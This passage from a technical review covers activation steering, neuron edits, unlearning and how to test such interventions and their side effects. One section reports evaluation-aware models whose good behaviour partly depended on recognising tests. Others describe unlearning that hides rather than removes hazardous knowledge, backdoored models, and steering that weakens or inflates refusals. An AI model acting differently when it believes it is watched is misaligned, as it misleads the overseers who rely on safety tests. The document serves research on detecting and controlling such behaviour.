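They tested this on three traits from Chen and colleagues' work (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). The next table shows how strongly the responses expressed the trait, averaged over the three. They set each steering method to the strength at which its responses were as coherent as those produced with the prompt.

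| Method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Imitation with constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Imitation with strength set per token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Imitation with constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Imitation with strength set per token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
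| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The ordinary steering vector, which much of the research on unwanted traits uses, performs worst by a wide margin. Setting the strength separately for each token helps a lot when steering at one layer. Steering at all layers helps more, and it then hardly matters whether the strength is constant or varies by token. Later layers seem able to redistribute a constant steering effect to the tokens that need it.

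On AxBench, training a vector to imitate the prompt's activations at a single layer scored 0.903 on the larger Gemma model with constant strength and 0.900 with strength set per token. On the smaller, 2-billion-weight model, this worked worse than training the vector to make the desired responses more likely. Steering still beat prompting overall on the smaller model because it expressed the concept more strongly, but the answers became noticeably less relevant to the question.

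Results were also mixed on instructions about format, such as answering in a given number of sections. When prompted, four models followed these instructions 62% to 86% of the time, and the best steering method beat prompting in only two of them. A single direction cannot express "two sections" and "three sections" separately, and for several instruction types the training barely reduced the difference between the steered activations and those the prompt produces. Combining a prompt with per-token steering at one layer worked best. The models then complied 83% to 93% of the time, although three of the four became less coherent.

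All these benchmarks measure how well a method adds something to a response, which limits their use for somebody who wants to remove a behaviour. For example, a method that can make a model sycophantic may not be able to make a sycophantic model honest.

### Steering with single neurons

A layer's neurons can supply steering vectors without extra training. Each layer contains an MLP, a block of several thousand neurons. A neuron with activation a adds a·w to the model's running activation h, where w is a vector fixed by the weights. Strengthening a neuron therefore has the same form as steering, with w in place of v.

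Researchers had mostly avoided neurons because many respond to several unrelated kinds of text, but two groups returned to them in November 2026. Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add instead of what activates them (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, 2026). One neuron in a Llama model responds both to a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

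In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) reached a similar view using a Qwen model with 35 billion weights. When they set the weakest 92% of the activations in its expert layers to zero at every step, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one that far outweighed the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

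Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons for steering in a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons, based on the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions and a readout of what they add to the output. The chosen neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their advantage is mainly convenience, since a developer can try a neuron without collecting examples of the trait. The AxBench results suggest that steering as well as a trained vector does not mean steering as well as a good prompt.

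Not every neuron is useful for steering a model. *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in a Qwen model up and then down, asking the model who it was each time. In about 4% of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be somebody or something other than an AI. Pushing one neuron made it introduce itself as a smallpox virus. The pushes were about as strong as the activations, and at that strength about a third of the replies changed when the same question was processed alongside different questions. The site used only one question, so a neuron with no visible effect there may still affect the model's behaviour elsewhere.

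### A model built from named concepts

The methods above search for concepts that a model developed without supervision. Guide Labs, a company that makes interpretable models, instead specified the concepts before training its model, Steerling-8B. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 8 billion weights and fills in masked tokens in blocks instead of always writing one token at a time.

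Guide Labs first extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. It then trained a classifier to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. Steerling learned to predict these labels while it learned to predict text. Just before the output, a special module rewrites the activation as a sum of concept directions kᵢ with weights cᵢ, plus a remainder m for everything the named concepts don't cover. The score of a possible token y is the dot product of this sum with a vector W_y, so it splits into separate contributions:

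score(y) = Σ cᵢ(kᵢ·W_y) + m·W_y

If a concept for praise has a weight of 2 and kᵢ·W_y is 0.5 for the word "brilliant", the concept adds exactly 1 to that word's score, and setting its weight to zero removes that 1. In an ordinary model, a developer has to measure a direction's contribution by experiment. However, setting the concept's weight to zero does not remove any praise the model has encoded in the remainder, and the sum does not show how earlier layers computed the weights.

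The concept module accounts for 4% of the weights. According to Guide Labs, Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Larger models in the company's experiments relied more on the named concepts and less on the remainder. All of these results come from the company that makes the model. A developer has to adopt the design from the start of pretraining, so it doesn't help with an existing model.

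### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

Researchers can also steer a model as an experiment, without intending to release the steered version. Safety tests are much less informative if a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, and its responses may not mention that it has. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found such cases when Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Some descriptions indicated that Claude took the situation to be an evaluation, although its responses never mentioned this.

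Such a description doesn't show whether the belief affected what Claude did. To find out, a developer can compute a direction from the difference between the model's activations on obvious tests and on realistic requests, suppress that direction, and repeat the safety test. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Some of these interventions increased misaligned behaviour, according to the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. At least part of the good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test.

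Another possible explanation is that the suppressed direction also carries a more general suspicion that a request is odd, which helps a model refuse real users' requests too. Steering in a random direction of the same length would reveal damage that any disturbance causes, but it wouldn't separate these two kinds of suspicion.

### Making a change permanent

A developer can build most kinds of steering into the weights. Adding αv at every token is the same as adding a constant to a layer's output. To project a direction u out for good, the developer replaces every matrix W that writes into the running activation with

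W′ = W − uuᵀW

after which no output of W′ has any component along u. Another edit makes the strength depend on the input. For two vectors v and s,

W′ = W + vsᵀ gives W′x = Wx + (s·x)v

so the model adds v in proportion to how far its input x extends along s.

This last formula helps explain an edit that attracted much attention in late 2026. Researchers had asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights better at mathematics, and Astra did so with a short program that changed the weights directly, without training. The researchers presented this as the start of a new way of programming neural networks. Zhi Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the edit is a special case of steering. Qwen often got stuck repeating itself, so Astra wrote short texts with and without repetition and computed a direction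 from the difference. It then changed Qwen's weights to push the activations along that direction, with a strength that depended linearly on the activations themselves.

Wang and colleagues improved on the edit by training the vector that sets the strength. They also found that Astra's short artificial texts gave a much better direction than Qwen's real attempts at problems, presumably because the artificial pairs differed in little besides repetition. The edit fixed a fault that was holding back abilities the model already had, so it doesn't show that a developer could add new abilities this way.

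Changing a single fact requires a more precise edit. Suppose that the input k to one weight matrix represents "the capital of France" and that the developer wants the output t, which leads the model to answer "Lyon". The smallest change that achieves this is

W′ = W + (t − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

Multiplying both sides by k confirms that W′k = t. For any other input x, the output changes by (t − Wk) × (k·x)/(k·k). This change is zero if x is at right angles to k, and half the change made for k if k·x is half of k·k, so the edit may also cause wrong answers to questions about other French cities or other capitals.

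The formula also assumes that the model retrieves the fact in one place. Shone and Dunlap found in *Part 1* of their work that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. A strong edit at one point can still override the answer to a particular question, but the other neurons keep supplying the original fact, and the model may give the original answer to a question that relies more on them.

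### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove a whole subject from a finished model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. The developer collects documents on the subject and a second set of ordinary text, then briefly trains the model to do badly on the first and stay the same on the second. This is much cheaper than filtering the data and pretraining again. RMU, one of the best-known methods, works on the activations. With h₀ for the original model's activations, it minimises

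‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + λ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

where u is a random direction and c a large number. The first term replaces the activations on hazardous text with noise, and the second preserves the activations on everything else.

Training can reduce this loss without removing the knowledge. The model only has to recognise hazardous text and disrupt its own processing when it does, which is probably a smaller change to the weights than erasing facts spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found signs of this when they used the cybersecurity questions in WMDP to compare the neurons of publicly available unlearned models with those of the originals. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. They liken the mechanism behind generalising unlearning to a backdoor whose trigger is the hazardous subject and whose hidden behaviour is failure.

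The fine-tuning attacks by O'Brien and colleagues and by Shilov and colleagues also suggest that unlearning can suppress knowledge without removing it. Fine-tuning overcame RMU much sooner than strict data filtering, and circuit breaking was undone by training on Wikipedia text that could hardly have taught the model the missing biology. A low score on hazardous questions is therefore weak evidence that unlearning has worked, because a model that has lost the knowledge and one that merely fails to use it give the same wrong answers. The difference matters more for a model whose weights anyone can download than for one that users can reach only through a company's servers, where they cannot fine-tune it or switch off its neurons.

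## Testing whether a feature intervention has its intended effect

Steering results can be as ambiguous as unlearning results. Suppose a developer subtracts a sycophancy vector and the model stops agreeing with users' mistakes. The change may have reduced sycophancy, but it may instead have made the model contradict users even when they are right, or disrupted the model so much that it agrees less often in general. To tell these possibilities apart, the developer has to plan the comparisons before running the experiment.

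### State the prediction in advance

Before looking at any test results, the developer should write down which behaviour they expect the intervention to change, in which direction and by how much. They should also decide in advance which layer to intervene on, how strongly to intervene, which comparisons to make and what counts as passing.

Steering experiments involve many settings. Trying nine layers at eight strengths, for example, means testing 72. If the vector did nothing and each setting had an independent 5% chance of looking significant, there would be a 97.5% chance that at least one did (1 − 0.95⁷²). Neighbouring settings give similar results, so the true figure is lower, but the best of many settings still tends to look better than it is.

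Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, guarded against this by splitting the data. For sycophancy, Raj used 900 examples to compute the vector, 300 to choose the layer and strength, and 300 for a final test with those settings frozen. Repeating this across seven traits and four models with 7 or 8 billion weights gave 109 frozen settings. On two-choice questions, these settings shifted the probability of the answer that shows the trait by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the data used to choose them and 12.4 points on the final test. Choosing the settings had not inflated the result, although both sets contained the same kind of question.

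Measuring a rival trait that the vector should not strengthen also helps. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026), researchers steered Llama, OLMo and Qwen models towards one of two competing frameworks and scored the responses for both. They fixed their predictions before generating each of two further sets of responses. As predicted, written instructions selectively shifted responses towards the intended framework in all three models, but the opposing vectors either moved both scores the same way or had hardly any effect. Someone who scored only one framework could have mistaken a shift in both for successful steering.

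### Test detection on new text, then test control

The developer should next check that the feature detects the concept in text that was not used to find it. This text should include near misses, which resemble the concept but are not examples of it. If a sycophancy feature is as active on deserved praise as on sycophancy, it detects praise, and subtracting it could make the model reluctant to acknowledge when users are right.

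In September 2026, Drechsel and Herbold applied a strict version of this test in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*. They measured how well a feature separated its concept from neutral text and from rival concepts, such as French from German, and how often it gave false alarms on each. The feature's score was the lowest of these results, so doing well on neutral text could not make up for confusing two languages.

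They then tested control separately, using 15 tasks and ten models with between 70 million and 9 billion weights. For a concept such as gender, they compared three ways of finding a direction:

- **Activation values.** Put "she" and then "he" into the same sentence, record the activation at that word each time and subtract. The average over many sentences is an ordinary steering vector.
- **Activation gradients.** Stop just before the word. Compute how the loss on "she" would change with each number in the activation, do the same for "he", and average the difference.
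- **Weight gradients.** Do the same for the model's weights. The result is a permanent edit instead of a steering vector.

The researchers scored control by how far each intervention could raise or lower the probability of the target word without noticeably worsening the model's general predictions. Ordinary steering vectors were the best detectors, while weight gradients gave the most control. Activation gradients gave about twice as much control as activation values, but most of this advantage disappeared when they did not select a layer. SAE features gave the least control, changing the probability by an average of five percentage points.

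A simplified example shows how a direction that detects a behaviour well can be poor at steering it. Suppose an activation has two numbers that rise together, but only the first affects whether later layers produce flattery. If flattering responses average (2, 6) and other responses average (0, 0), the steering vector is the difference, (2, 6). The second number helps this vector detect flattery, but a step of length 1 along the vector changes the first number by only 0.32, compared with 1 for a step of the same length along (1, 0), the direction a gradient would give.

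Timing may also contribute to the gap. Activation values differ only after "she" or "he" has appeared, whereas steering has to act before the model picks the word. When Drechsel and Herbold selected SAE features from activations before the word, the average effect rose only from 5 to 7.5 points, so timing probably doesn't explain the whole gap. They measured the probability of a single target word, and the ranking of methods could differ for a trait like sycophancy, which develops over a whole answer.

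Other work supports testing detection and control separately. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation* (2026), broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE features of a Gemma model with 2 billion weights. The feature for a vector's concept was among its top 20 features in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. Good detection isn't necessary for control either, since the neurons that Shone and Dunlap chose steered well but were weaker detectors than trained classifiers.

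### Vary the strength in both directions

A dose-response curve shows the behaviour at a range of intervention strengths, including zero. Raj used nine strengths, from −2 to 2. If the vector represents the trait, adding it should strengthen the trait and subtracting it should weaken the trait. If both strengthen the trait, the cause may be a general disturbance to the model.

Raj's tests on written answers show why both directions matter. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the trait, and the table gives the average scores across the four models.

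| Trait | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as expected. Adding the hallucination vector raised hallucination, but subtracting it did not have the expected effect, which Raj would have missed by testing only addition. The test used only 24 prompts per trait, and nobody checked the scores against human judgements, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

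Test prompts must leave room for the behaviour to change in the intended direction. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a vector that makes a Gemma model with 9 billion weights explain things by analogy. Adding the vector raised the analogy score from 2.74 to 3.53. To test subtracting it, the researchers switched to prompts that naturally elicit analogies, and the score fell from 3.22 to 2.41. On creative writing prompts, the vector produced more analogies and slightly longer responses with no loss of fluency, which counts against the possibility that it merely made the text simpler.

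Adding and subtracting a vector can have opposite effects even if the researchers' explanation of those effects is wrong. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Adding it raised their score for the truthful answer by 4.23, and subtracting it lowered the score by 3.90. They then turned each of 64 facts into two prompts, one from a user who had the fact wrong and one from a user who had it right.

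They ran this test on Qwen and on a DeepSeek model, with two scoring methods for each. In all four combinations, the vector made the correct answer more likely when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also made the correct answer less likely when the user was right. This suggests the vector made the model disagree with users whether or not they were mistaken.

### Hewitt's experiments on linearity

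A curve measured at two or three strengths may not extend to others. Extending it relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the usual assumption that moving further along a direction gives more of the same concept. The same hypothesis implies that adding two directions gives both concepts together.

In November 2026, Hewitt used gradient descent to train vectors that are counterexamples to both claims. A KL penalty in the training limited other changes to the model's responses. One direction steers the model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and only towards that task. One of these tasks is writing with negative sentiment. Adding two other vectors together steers the model towards a task unrelated to the task of either vector.

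This is possible because later layers don't respond in proportion to their input. Suppose one neuron computes A = max(0, s − 1) and another computes B = max(0, s − 3), where s is the amount along the direction. If A − 2B drives one task and B drives another, the same direction does two different things:

| Amount s | A | B | First task (A − 2B) | Second task (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
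| 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

One objection is that gradient descent can find unnatural vectors unlike anything the model uses, so the results may not apply to a difference of means or an SAE feature. Hewitt sees no reason to consider these more natural than optimised vectors. He argues that an average of activations is also an odd object in a space with thousands of dimensions, and that optimised vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He invites critics to define naturalness formally and show that their definition rules out his examples. He accepts that such a definition may exist and that some directions may be linear.

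The objection still has some merit, since a vector can steer well without resembling anything that occurs in normal use. The analogy vector, for example, behaved in an orderly way over the strengths its researchers tried. But a developer can't tell in advance whether a given vector will do the same, so the curve should include the exact strength they intend to use.

### Compare with random directions

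Any large enough disturbance changes what a model writes, so the developer should repeat the experiment with random directions of the same length. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, random vectors left the overall score at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports a clearer contrast at the highest strength, where its steering vectors mostly scored above 0.9 and a random direction scored 0.01.

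A promising direction can fail this comparison. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. They built a probe direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect such models. Steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions, so the detection method did not provide control. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor in a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but somebody who downloads a suspect model wouldn't know the trigger.

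The comparison also needs to include the unsteered model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a strengthened refusal feature with a random feature in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using XSTest.

| Steering | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 3.2% |
| Random feature | 2.3% | 3.1% |
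| Refusal feature | 95.0% | 51.6% |

The refusal feature clearly outperformed the random one on unsafe prompts, but only 26.5 points of the 93-point gap were an improvement over no steering. The rest came from the random feature lowering the measured refusal rate. He and colleagues identified refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a garbled answer would have counted as compliance. The refusal feature also made the model refuse half of the safe prompts, which would be unacceptable in most products.

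Equal length is a fairly weak standard for comparing directions, because directions of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues instead adjusted the strength of every direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount, measured by KL divergence. Random directions then had, on average, 26.5% of the real vector's effect.

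Raj used a similar control and found an average effect near zero, possibly because the average combined attempts to strengthen each trait with attempts to weaken it. If a random disturbance tends to make a model less sycophantic, it helps attempts to weaken sycophancy and hinders attempts to strengthen it, so the effects cancel in the average. It is therefore better to report results for strengthening and weakening separately.

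The number of random directions limits how strong the evidence can be. If k out of B random directions do at least as well as the real vector, the usual estimate of the probability of such a result by chance is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 19 random directions, the p-value cannot fall below 5%. Luo and colleagues wanted it below 1% after correcting for three sets of controls, a correction that multiplied the smallest p-value by three. They first used 100 directions per set, so the lowest possible value was 3/101, or about 3%, and no vector could have passed. They then used 320 per set.

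For another control, they swapped the positive and negative responses in randomly chosen training pairs before averaging. This keeps the topics and style of the data but should remove the trait. Four of the 320 resulting vectors (1.25%) had a larger effect than the real one, so the real vector missed the 1% threshold.

However, this control is stricter than it looks. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector d, randomly swapping the labels within pairs would always produce a multiple of d, in the same or the opposite direction. In the actual data, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. A developer who uses shuffled labels should report these cosines, because a vector's failure to outperform near-copies of itself is weak evidence that it doesn't work.

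Outperforming random directions also doesn't show that the developer has found the direction the model uses. Directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to Luo and colleagues' vector produced 73% of its effect, so many different directions can pass this test.

### Compare with a plain prompt

A written instruction is the obvious alternative to steering, and it beat every other method in the original AxBench results. Comparing the two is fair only if both get a similar amount of tuning. A developer who picks the best of nine steering strengths should also try several instructions on the same prompts, then compare the best strength with the best instruction in the final test. Testing the two methods together is also worthwhile, because steering can be a useful addition to a prompt even when it works less well than the prompt alone.

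### Use new prompts and written answers

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that the effects of steering varied from prompt to prompt, and concluded that steering vectors were not a universal solution. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the problem to the training pairs. Steering worked better when the activation differences from separate pairs pointed in similar directions. The steering vector is the average of these differences, so it represents none of them well when they point in many directions. A developer can check this before steering by computing the cosines between the differences.

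An average can also hide prompts on which steering backfires. Luo and colleagues measured an average gain of 4.23 across 128 questions, but on seven of them the score moved by at least 1.5 in the wrong direction. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends publishing examples where a method fails. Reporting the share of prompts on which scores get worse would also reveal such failures.

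The final prompts should cover subjects that the earlier ones did not. Raj computed sycophancy vectors from questions about either politics or language research and tested each on the other subject. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases. When a vector had clearly worked on its own subject, it typically kept a little under half of its effect on the other.

Luo and colleagues found less transfer when they tested three models on 1,024 new factual questions. In Qwen, steering still shifted the scores towards the correct answers, but the model did not choose correctly more often. Steering did not produce this shift in the other two models. A developer should therefore check for changes in a model's answers as well as in their probabilities.

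Most of these tests had the model choose between fixed answers, which is easy to score, but according to Harabor and colleagues, multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Raj had to discard 12 of 288 sets of written answers because at least one answer in each set never ended. All 12 came from one Llama model.

The format can change which model passes. In Luo and colleagues' tests with mistaken and correct users, Qwen passed by one of the two automatic scoring methods and DeepSeek failed by both. When human raters read freely written answers on the same kind of test, DeepSeek passed because steering led it to correct mistaken users about 17 percentage points more often without making it noticeably worse with users who were right. Qwen improved by less than two points and failed. The answers were limited to 64 tokens, so they provide little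 evidence about long conversations.

Luo and colleagues also tried to replace the raters with a language model, but its agreement with the human labels scored 0.56, well below the 0.80 they had required in advance. An automatic judge therefore needs to be tested before it is used to assess whether steering worked.

A developer also can't rely on asking the model about its behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models while the models either answered questionnaires about risk-taking or performed tasks that involved risk. The directions that affected the questionnaire answers were largely separate from those that affected choices in the tasks, so a steered model could describe itself as cautious and still take risks.

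### Remove the feature and restore it

Even if adding a feature's vector produces a behaviour, the model may normally produce that behaviour in another way. To test whether the model uses the feature, the developer can remove it on prompts where the behaviour usually appears, either by projecting its direction out of the activations or by setting the SAE feature to zero. If the model depends on the feature, the behaviour should become rarer.

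Restoring the feature tests the same claim in the other direction. Putting back exactly what was removed at the same layer only recreates the original activation, so a success there proves nothing. A more informative test takes the amount of the feature from a response that shows the trait and inserts it into one that doesn't. For a direction u of length 1, the developer replaces the second response's activation h with

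h + (u·h* − u·h)u

where h* is the activation from the response with the trait. Take u = (0.6, 0.8), h* = (4, 2) and h = (0.8, −0.6). The amounts along u are 4 and 0, so the new activation is (0.8, −0.6) + 4u = (3.2, 2.6). It contains as much of the feature as h* and is otherwise unchanged.

Adding and removing a feature can give different answers:

| Adding it produces the behaviour | Removing it reduces the behaviour | Likely explanation |
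|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the feature for this behaviour |
| Yes | No | The feature can trigger the behaviour, but the model usually produces it another way |
| No | Yes | The behaviour needs the feature and something else, or removal damaged the model |
| No | No | The feature accompanies the behaviour without causing it |

The second row is the most troublesome for a developer who wants to remove a habit, but a failed removal isn't conclusive. Shone and Dunlap found that facts usually survive until many neurons change, and a behaviour may likewise survive the loss of one feature that contributes to it. The developer should therefore also try removing related features together.

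Removing a feature needs a different control from adding one. In an activation with 4,096 numbers, the component along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of the activation's length, so projecting it out changes almost nothing. A fairer comparison is to remove a direction for an unrelated concept whose component is about as large as the feature's.

### A protocol for one trait

The following protocol is an illustration, and its sample sizes and thresholds are not an accepted standard. It tests the prediction that subtracting a sycophancy vector will make the model agree with a user's factual mistakes less often, by at least 10 percentage points.

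The developer computes the vector from 600 pairs of responses and uses 200 separate prompts to choose the layer, the strength and the best of ten written instructions. The final test uses 400 facts on new subjects, each with one prompt from a user who is wrong about the fact and one from a user who is right. The model writes free-form answers, which are judged by a language model that has already agreed with human raters on at least 90% of 200 other answers.

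| Test | Material | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 200 new sycophantic responses and 200 near misses, such as deserved praise | The vector ranks the sycophantic response higher in at least 85% of comparisons |
| Main effect | 400 prompts from mistaken users | Agreement falls by at least 10 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall stays above 5 |
| Correct users | 400 prompts from users who are right | The 95% interval rules out a fall in agreement of 5 points or more |
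| Dose-response | 200 prompts from mistaken users at full and half strength in both directions, and at zero | Subtraction lowers agreement, addition raises it, and full strength does more than half |
| Random directions | 99 directions on 100 prompts, matched by their effect on unrelated text | None lowers agreement as much as the vector does on the same prompts |
| Plain prompt | The chosen instruction on all 800 prompts, alone and with steering | Steering does at least as well, or improves on the instruction by 5 points when added to it |
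| Removal and restoration | 400 prompts from mistaken users | Removal lowers agreement and restoration raises it, with 95% intervals that exclude zero |

The main test needs several hundred prompts because smaller samples are too noisy. If agreement falls from 40% to 25%, the 95% interval around the 15-point fall is about ±6 points with 400 prompts and ±18 points with 50. The smaller test could not distinguish that fall from no change. These figures treat the steered and unsteered answers as independent samples. Comparing them prompt by prompt usually narrows the interval.

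The tests also differ in what a failure means. A vector that passes every test except the comparison with the plain prompt does work, but the developer has little reason to use it. A vector that makes the model agree less often with correct users has made it more contrary, and a higher strength would probably make this worse. After any failure, the developer can choose another layer or vector, but the next final test needs new prompts because the results on the old ones have influenced the choice.

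## Measuring the side effects of feature interventions

That protocol measures only sycophancy and closely related behaviour, so a vector could pass every test in it and still change how a model responds to harmful requests. Researchers who have tested a wider range of behaviour have often found side effects, some larger than the intended effect.

### How a change spreads

Features overlap because a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. If the directions for two concepts have a cosine of 0.3, adding 5 units of one also adds 1.5 units of the other.

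Side effects don't require such an overlap, however, because later layers respond to the whole activation. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, approximates the effect on a feature j in a later layer as

change in feature j ≈ α × (gⱼ·d)

where d is the added direction, α is the strength, and gⱼ is the gradient of feature j with respect to the activation. The approximation holds only for small changes.

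*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes refusal as a threshold on a score w·h, where h is the activation and w is a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding a steering vector v at strength α changes the score by α(w·v). Suppose the model refuses when the score is above 3, and w·v is −0.8. A plainly harmful request with a score of 5 falls to 3.4 at α = 2, so the model still refuses, but at α = 3 it falls to 2.6 and the model complies. A harmful request in more innocent wording might start at 3.5, so the model would comply at α = 1. Steering in the opposite direction raises the scores, so the model might start to refuse harmless requests. A test that used only plainly harmful requests at low strength would miss these changes.

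### What to measure

At a minimum, a developer should compare the model with and without the intervention on the following:

| What to measure | Example of a test | Sign of a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects | Lower accuracy |
| Coherence | Ratings of free-form answers | Repetitive or garbled text |
| Refusal of harmful requests | HarmBench, StrongREJECT, the unsafe prompts in XSTest | More or less compliance |
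| Refusal of harmless requests | The safe prompts in XSTest | More or fewer refusals |
| Other traits | Tests of honesty, bias, sycophancy and political views | A change in either direction |

The last row has no natural limit. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, cover a good part of it with 18 datasets in nine areas. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion weights to reduce refusal, hallucination or bias, using five steering methods, and measured the effect on every other area. They summarise the unintended changes as

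√( average of (score with steering − score without)² )

If three test scores stay the same and a fourth changes by 20 points, the root-mean-square change is 10 points, while the plain average is 5. Squaring also prevents a gain on one test from cancelling a loss on another. However, improvements count as much as damage, so a developer still has to look at the separate scores.

Siu and colleagues discarded steering settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much, as measured by KL divergence, but side effects still appeared. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and favouring particular brands, were the most vulnerable, with scores worsening by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgements by up to 26%. Although it would be hard to guess from the vector's name, steering against hallucination shifted political views, by up to 25%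 to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

### An audit of preventative steering

Preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, was thought to have few side effects. Chen and Arditi recommended it in 2025 because it preserved accuracy on MMLU. In November 2026, Tang, Murillo and colleagues checked whether it also left refusals unchanged (*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*).

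One study used Chen and colleagues' method to compute vectors for sycophancy and hallucination in a Llama model with 8 billion weights and Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on data showing one of the traits while adding that trait's vector at strengths from 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) to 3, in steps of 0.25. At each strength they measured the trait, coherence, MMLU accuracy and compliance with harmful requests on three safety benchmarks.

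Steering against hallucination made the models much less likely to comply with HarmBench's harmful requests:

| Model | HarmBench attack success, strength 0 | HarmBench attack success, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The intervention affected refusal far more than hallucination, the trait it was meant to reduce. Most of the change in refusal had already happened at a strength of 1.25, when hallucination was still above 96% in every model. Compliance fell in the same way on StrongREJECT, but not on XSTest. In the two Qwen models, compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts levelled off at 25–30% and 37–43%, while compliance on the other two benchmarks approached zero.

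Much of this apparent gain may come from preventing damage. Without steering, HarmBench attack success was 61% after Llama was fine-tuned on the hallucination data, compared with 8% after the sycophancy data. The figures were 72% and 20% for the smaller Qwen model, and 91% and 48% for the larger one. The hallucination data therefore seem to have weakened refusals by themselves. Perhaps a model that learns to invent an answer to any question also learns not to refuse, and the vector supplies some of this willingness during training, so the weights have less to learn. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also did not compare the vector with a random one, so another disturbance during training might have had a similar effect.

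Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects on safety, and their direction varied by benchmark. The table shows the change in harmful compliance between strengths 0 and 3.

| Model | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | XSTest, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 8.2% to 11.9% | no figure | 8.5% to about 6.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 20% to 14% | 17% to 5% | slight rise |
| Qwen 14B | 48% to 48% | 67% to 61% | 42% to 59% |

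A developer who tested the larger Qwen model only on StrongREJECT would have concluded that steering made it safer, but its XSTest results suggested the opposite. Sycophancy itself fell to 27.9% in Llama, 59.8% in the smaller Qwen model and 76.4% in the larger one.

Ability and coherence scores did not reflect any of this. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the strength changed, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly.

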